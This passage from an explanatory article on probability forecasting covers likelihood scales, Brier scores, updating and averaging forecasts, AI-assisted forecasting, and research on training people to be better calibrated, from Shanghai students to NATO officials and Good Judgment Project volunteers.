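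This is EFSA's current scale. The minutes of EFSA's *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026) record that a preliminary review in July found the guidance still valid. The public page *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* still shows an older draft scale with seven ranges, on which "extremely likely" means 99–100% instead of the current 95–99%.

### 50% as a finding and 50% as a shrug

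A forecaster may say 50% because the evidence supports it. If 40 of 80 comparable wars had ended in a ceasefire within six months, and the news since then had been evenly balanced, 50% would be a real estimate, and the forecaster would think 20% too low and 80% too high. Other people, including many survey respondents, say 50% because they have no idea, and they would not object to either figure.

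Changing the deadline is a good way to tell a 50% that is an estimate from one that means "I don't know." Someone who means "I don't know" may give 50% for a ceasefire by 30 September and 50% for one by 31 December. Together, those answers imply that the countries have no chance of signing one from October through December, which the person almost certainly doesn't believe.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the possible outcomes should divide the probability equally among them, which gives 50% only when there are two. Suppose five candidates are running to lead a party, and the forecaster has no reason to favour any of them. Each should get 20%, since giving each 50% would add up to 250%. If the forecaster scores all five forecasts after the vote, 50% each earns an average Brier score of 0.25. With 20% each, the winner adds 0.64 and the four losers add 0.04 each, for a better (lower)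 average of 0.16.

Equal shares are only a starting point. If one of the five is already the deputy leader, a base rate for deputies is a better estimate than 20%. The ceasefire question has two possible answers, but the forecaster starts below 50% because such wars rarely end within six months.

### When to stay put, and when to be certain

When an outcome depends mostly on chance, most news is almost equally likely whichever way things turn out, so the ratio is close to 1. News about whether the euro will rise this month tends to be like this, because traders have usually acted on it already. A report with a ratio of 1.1 moves a 50% forecast to only 52%. Five independent reports of that kind move it to 62%, so a forecaster who goes to 80% after reading them is giving them too much weight.

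A forecaster can also make the mistake of staying too close to the base rate. If the two governments publish an agreed text and a date for signing it, that might be 20 times as likely when a ceasefire is coming as when one isn't. The forecaster should then move from 15% to 78% in one step.

Evidence can't change a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, because zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still zero. But a forecaster who puts the chance that a deal is near at 0.1% would move to about 50% after seeing a report that is 1,000 times as likely if a deal is near as if it isn't.

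Certainty is therefore justified only when the answer is settled, for example when the Secretary-General's office has confirmed both signatures or the question's wording rules out an outcome. Even on the morning of 1 January, a forecaster who has seen no announcement should allow for a late-night signing that nobody has reported yet.

When making decisions, people can often treat a very high or very low probability as if it were 100% or 0%. EFSA calls this "practical certainty". How high or low the probability must be depends on what is at stake. A 1% chance of a missile attack might be low enough for a company posting a parcel to ignore, but not for one sending a tanker with 25 people on board.

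### Asking more than one person

Averaging several people's forecasts is one of the easiest ways to improve them. If three people put the chance of a ceasefire at 10%, 20% and 45%, their average forecast is 25%.

| Outcome | Brier scores of the three people | Average of their scores | Score for the 25% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceasefire | 0.01, 0.04, 0.20 | 0.084 | 0.063 |
| Ceasefire | 0.81, 0.64, 0.30 | 0.584 | 0.563 |

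Whether or not the event happens, the averaged forecast's squared error is about 0.02 lower than the three forecasters' average squared error. The difference always equals the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, so averaging identical forecasts gains nothing. The averaged forecast won't necessarily beat the best of the three forecasters, but nobody knows in July who that will be.

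The same person can give different estimates for the same case. *How generalizable is good judgment?* describes a study in which 27 family doctors estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. A forecaster working alone can make a second estimate a week later, without looking at the first, and average the two.

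A plain average can be too cautious when people know different things. If four analysts start at 50% and each learns a separate fact that raises their forecast to 70%, their average is 70%. Someone who knew all four facts would multiply the even starting odds by 7/3 four times and reach 97%. The Good Judgment Project therefore averaged its volunteers' forecasts in a form based on odds, then usually moved the result away from 50% by an amount estimated from past questions. Mellers and colleagues report that this was up to 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from a control group. If all four analysts had read the same report, moving their average further from 50% would make the combined forecast overconfident.

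Forecasters may do better if they talk to each other first. In the Good Judgment Project, teams were more accurate than people working alone in all four years. Team members can share information and correct one another, though their mistakes are less independent and so less likely to cancel out.

Forecasters can write down their own numbers before any discussion, so that nobody simply repeats the most senior person's opinion. For EFSA's *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, which looked at ways of killing germs in pig protein, experts had a week to judge nine processes. Each sent in a probability range for every process without consulting the others.

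### Asking an AI system

Forecasters can also consult a language model. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), people answered forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. Their forecasts were roughly a quarter more accurate than those of people whose assistant was a weaker model that didn't make forecasts. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from simply discussing the question.

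The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on extinction risks, also compares AI models with people on a test called ForecastBench. The test uses questions whose answers aren't known yet, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, but the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

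A forecaster can include a language model's estimate when averaging several opinions. Asking three models is probably less useful than asking three people, since the models were trained on much of the same text and are likely to share mistakes.

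## Whether people can be trained to think in probabilities

Someone can understand every step of the ceasefire forecast and still answer the next question with "nobody can know". Researchers have tried to change this habit with school lessons, quizzes, video courses and a two-minute warning.

Training can target three skills: understanding what a probability claims, calibration, and resolution, or telling likely events from unlikely ones.

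A person can improve one of these skills without the others. An overconfident person could become better calibrated by moving all their probabilities towards 50%, without learning anything about which claims are likelier. A better score after training therefore doesn't show what people have learned.

### Six lessons in Shanghai

Li (2000), in *Chinese Students' Understanding of Probability*, first tested 567 students in grades 6, 8 and 12. The outcome approach was one of the main misconceptions in every grade. Grade 8 students did about as well as grade 6 students despite two more years of school. Neither group had studied probability. Grade 12 students did better, perhaps because some had taken a short unit on probability.

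Li then gave six lessons to 49 grade 8 students in Shanghai. They rolled dice, flipped coins and tried to work out how many of 20 playing cards were red without turning them all over. One class also watched computer simulations of long series of trials, while the other read the results on paper. Both classes improved by similar amounts.

One test question asked what a 50% chance of drawing a white marble from a bag means. Before the lessons, 11 of the 49 students chose the best answer, that about 50 out of 100 draws would be white. Afterwards, 39 did. One student first chose "may be white or may be black", which treats 50% as "don't know". After the lessons, the student chose the answer about 100 draws and explained why it was better than a similar one about ten draws.

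The outcome approach was harder to change. Before the lessons, Li asked whether a forecast of a 30% chance of rain was accurate if the next day was dry, and 26 students judged it by that single result. One called it accurate because a dry day was more likely than a wet one, and said that an 80% forecast would have been inaccurate. After the lessons, Li asked about a coach who gave a team a 30% chance of winning a match that it then lost, and 18 students used the outcome approach.

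The switch from weather to sport may partly explain even that modest drop, and Li had no untaught class for comparison. The two results are compatible, because a student can learn what 50% means over 100 draws and still think that a forecaster's job is to say what will happen tomorrow. Li suggests that lessons designed to correct the outcome approach might work better.

The lessons also led some students to start calculating probabilities in problems that were too hard for them. In interviews, four said that rolling an even number with one die and rolling three even numbers with three dice both had a 50% chance. The chance of three even numbers is one in eight.

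### Nearly 2,000 overconfident officials

Most people who advise governments know what a percentage means, but they may still be badly calibrated. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, nearly three-quarters of whom were serving in the military. The officials were studying at four military colleges, and more than 90% of most classes took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

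| Officials' answer | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57–58% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Sixteen percent would probably have done better by giving random numbers. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

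The officials who answered in percentages had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they considered likelier were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain. Officials who answered in words were also overconfident, so the use of percentages wasn't to blame.

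The officials also tended to give too high a probability to whichever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the sums averaged 110%, and 244 of them were above 100%.

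These were quick answers to a survey, and officials would presumably take more care over a real decision. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated their overconfidence, because even a careful person will seem overconfident on a test full of surprising facts. But the survey used more than 250 questions over the years, and Friedman found overconfidence in all 19 groups and on almost every subset of questions. Overconfidence was even greater in the 2,546 answers about future events.

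By comparison, when volunteers in the Good Judgment Project gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. The volunteers could look things up and revise their forecasts for months, so the difference doesn't prove that the officials had worse judgement. Members of the public who took one of the officials' surveys online were about as overconfident as the officials.

### A two-minute warning

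Friedman also tested a very short form of training. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the results, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions. Those who read the warning spent an average of two minutes on it and scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

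This is a surprisingly good result for so little effort. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier research and reports that telling people about their biases takes the least effort of any kind of training and seems to be the least effective.

However, the warning seems to have taught the officials to hedge rather than to judge the statements better. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 points for officials who saw no warning. Friedman estimates that this caution explains 91% of the improvement, though the margin of error includes 100%. A rough calculation also supports this explanation, since the officials who saw no warning would have scored about 0.27 on average if they had moved each answer 18% of the way towards 50%.

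Hedging still helps overconfident people. An official whose 90% claims are true 57% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.35, and could improve it to 0.25 by saying 60% instead. But if a forecaster's 90% claims are true 90% of the time, the same change would worsen their average score from 0.09 to 0.18.

The same warning could therefore harm people who are already cautious. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that found them underconfident. The unit's procedures may have overcorrected for its analysts' natural overconfidence, in which case a warning to be less certain would make its reports worse. In Friedman's study, the officials who read the warning still did worse on average than if they had always said 50%.

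### Learning from one's own mistakes

Calibration exercises show people their own errors. People answer a set of factual questions, say how confident they are in each answer, and then compare their confidence with the share they got right. Someone who said 80% for 20 answers but got only 12 right was overconfident, because 12 out of 20 is 60%. Researchers call this comparison performance feedback, as distinct from outcome feedback, which gives only the correct answers and a total score.

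Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* reviews studies of performance feedback and outcome feedback going back to 1958. Several found that performance feedback improved calibration, with exceptions including a recent study of people predicting the results of cancer trials. The evidence on outcome feedback is more mixed. Some studies found that it helped, but others found that it made people underconfident, or that people who saw the answers thought they had known them all along.

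Like weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and people who bet on horse races are well calibrated and quickly learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts seldom get such feedback, so some employers buy them training courses.

Kelly and Mandel tested one of these courses on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course, sold by Douglas Hubbard's company, takes three to four hours and has six video lessons and regular quizzes. It taught analysts to compare their confidence with a bet on a spinning wheel, and to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. Before and after the course, they answered 20 true/false questions about which of two cities was larger. They also estimated the populations of 20 cities, giving for each a range that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

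Averaged across the two tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to one. The final figure is close to zero because overconfidence on one task offset underconfidence on the other. The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved afterwards, but still missed the true figure about a quarter of the time or more. On the true/false questions, the analysts were already underconfident before the course, which made them more so.

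Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and didn't make analysts better at knowing when they were right. An analyst who improved on one task was no more likely to improve on the other. Confidence may have fallen partly because the course warned much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence. The study also had no untrained group, so practice at answering such questions could account for some of the change.

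Friedman cites this study as evidence that training improves accuracy, but it gives only qualified support. An employer should first find out whether its analysts are overconfident in their actual work.

### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence because it assigned people to training at random and then scored their forecasts of real events for months. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. At first, some volunteers received no training, some were trained in probability and others learned to imagine different scenarios. Each course took about 45 minutes.

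The probability course gave advice on reference classes and averaging, explained the difference between calibration and resolution, and warned about common biases. Volunteers on the scenario course learned to question their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%. In later years, the project combined the two courses and added quizzes and advice on politics.

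Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained volunteers who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year. They used the doubled Brier score, which gives a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question a score of 0.5.

| Year and training | Untrained average | Trained average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
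| 2012–13, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14, combined, with politics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15, combined, with politics | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years. Hedging by moving every forecast closer to 50% can't improve resolution, so the trained volunteers must also have become better at telling which events were likely.

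Training didn't help on every question. One question asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their numbers as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams had followed good advice but were unlucky, and they scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

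### Practice and ability

Experience alone didn't improve people's forecasts. Chang and colleagues found that untrained volunteers returning for another year did no better than untrained newcomers.

Volunteers who updated their forecasts often were more accurate, so training may have worked partly by encouraging people to update. In the first year, trained volunteers working alone made about 1.6 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained ones. Chang and colleagues found that more frequent updating explained a small part of the benefit of training that year and perhaps in the third year, but not in the other two. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they accounted for how early people made their first forecast and how often they revised it.

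After the first year, there was no sign that people who did well on tests of reasoning and numeracy gained more or less from the training than others. This is encouraging for employers who want to train a whole department. But entry to the project required a university degree in the first two years, and nearly everyone in it had volunteered for months of forecasting, so bored employees might learn less.

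### Which part of the training worked?

Nobody knows which part of the course made the difference. Tetlock (2015) explains in *Skillful Backward and Forward Reasoning in Time* that the project team was trying to win a competition, so it included everything that might help. To find the most useful part, researchers would have to give different parts to randomly chosen groups, which would take an even larger and more expensive tournament.

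Reference classes are the leading candidate for the part of the training that helped most. In the project's last year, trained volunteers could tick boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts explained with reference classes had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when trained volunteers ticked nothing (lower is better). In Tetlock's discussion, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who also led the project, said that participants considered reference classes the most important part of the training.

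But people may have used comparison classes mainly on questions where past cases were easy to find, and those questions may have been easier to forecast anyway. The ticks can be misleading. For example, forecasts with the box for reviewing past mistakes ticked had a poor average score of 1.04, probably because people review their mistakes after a forecast has gone badly, not because reviewing them makes people worse at forecasting.

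The first year's results also suggest that no single technique was essential. The scenario course didn't concentrate on base rates, yet it helped people who worked alone about as much as the probability course did. When Mellers and colleagues added volunteers who worked in teams or could see other people's forecasts to the comparison, the probability course helped slightly more. Both courses warned people about biases and made them think again before choosing a number, which may account for much of the benefit.

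There is little evidence that the advice on politics helped. The project added it in the third year, when the improvement from training fell to 6%. The advice may not have caused the fall, because the questions and many of the volunteers had also changed by then. But forecasts that people explained with the political principles were no more accurate than other forecasts.

### How long it lasts

Officials in Friedman's study answered the questions right after the two-minute warning, so the study doesn't show whether they would have remembered it the next day. Most of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course.

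The best evidence that the effects of training can last comes from the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues report that trained volunteers remained more accurate than untrained ones through two forecasting periods of eight to ten months each. But volunteers could reread the training materials and regularly saw their own scores, so the results don't show that people would remember a 45-minute course for a year without rereading it or making forecasts.

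Psychologists have had reason to doubt that training could have lasting effects. Some biases may persist even when people know about them, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still appear to have different lengths to someone who has just measured them. Tetlock thinks people have more control over their overconfidence than that. In a discussion with him, Daniel Kahneman, who did much of the research that established such biases, said that if the superforecasters' skills could be taught, he had been too pessimistic. He compared learning to use base rates to learning to ride a bicycle, which takes conscious effort at first and later becomes automatic.

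A short-lived effect could still be useful. Friedman suggests that organisations build such reminders into their standard procedures. If a two-minute warning helps only for an afternoon, an agency could print it at the top of the form its analysts use for estimates. The form could also show each analyst's record, so that underconfident analysts could see that the warning doesn't apply to them.

### What carries over to other subjects

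A person who becomes well calibrated on trivia questions won't necessarily be well calibrated about wars. Kelly and Mandel tested analysts on city populations after a course that used general knowledge questions. The analysts' ranges improved even though the subject was new, but the improvement didn't carry over to true/false questions about the same cities. Kelly and Mandel also cite two studies from the 1980s that found calibration hard to transfer from one kind of task to another.

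The Good Judgment Project's training had to work on many subjects because its questions ranged from elections to missile tests. A habit such as looking for past cases may be easier to apply to a new subject than a sense of how confident to be. But all the questions had clear answers within months, and the project didn't test whether trained volunteers also made better decisions about their own money or health.

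Taking part in the tournament may have changed how people think about politics. In Tetlock's discussion, Mellers reported that volunteers scored higher on a test of open-mindedness after four years than when they joined, and that fewer of them described themselves as strongly liberal or conservative. Open-mindedness increased more among people who had taken part for longer. Mellers warned that this was not strong evidence, because the least open-minded people may have dropped out.
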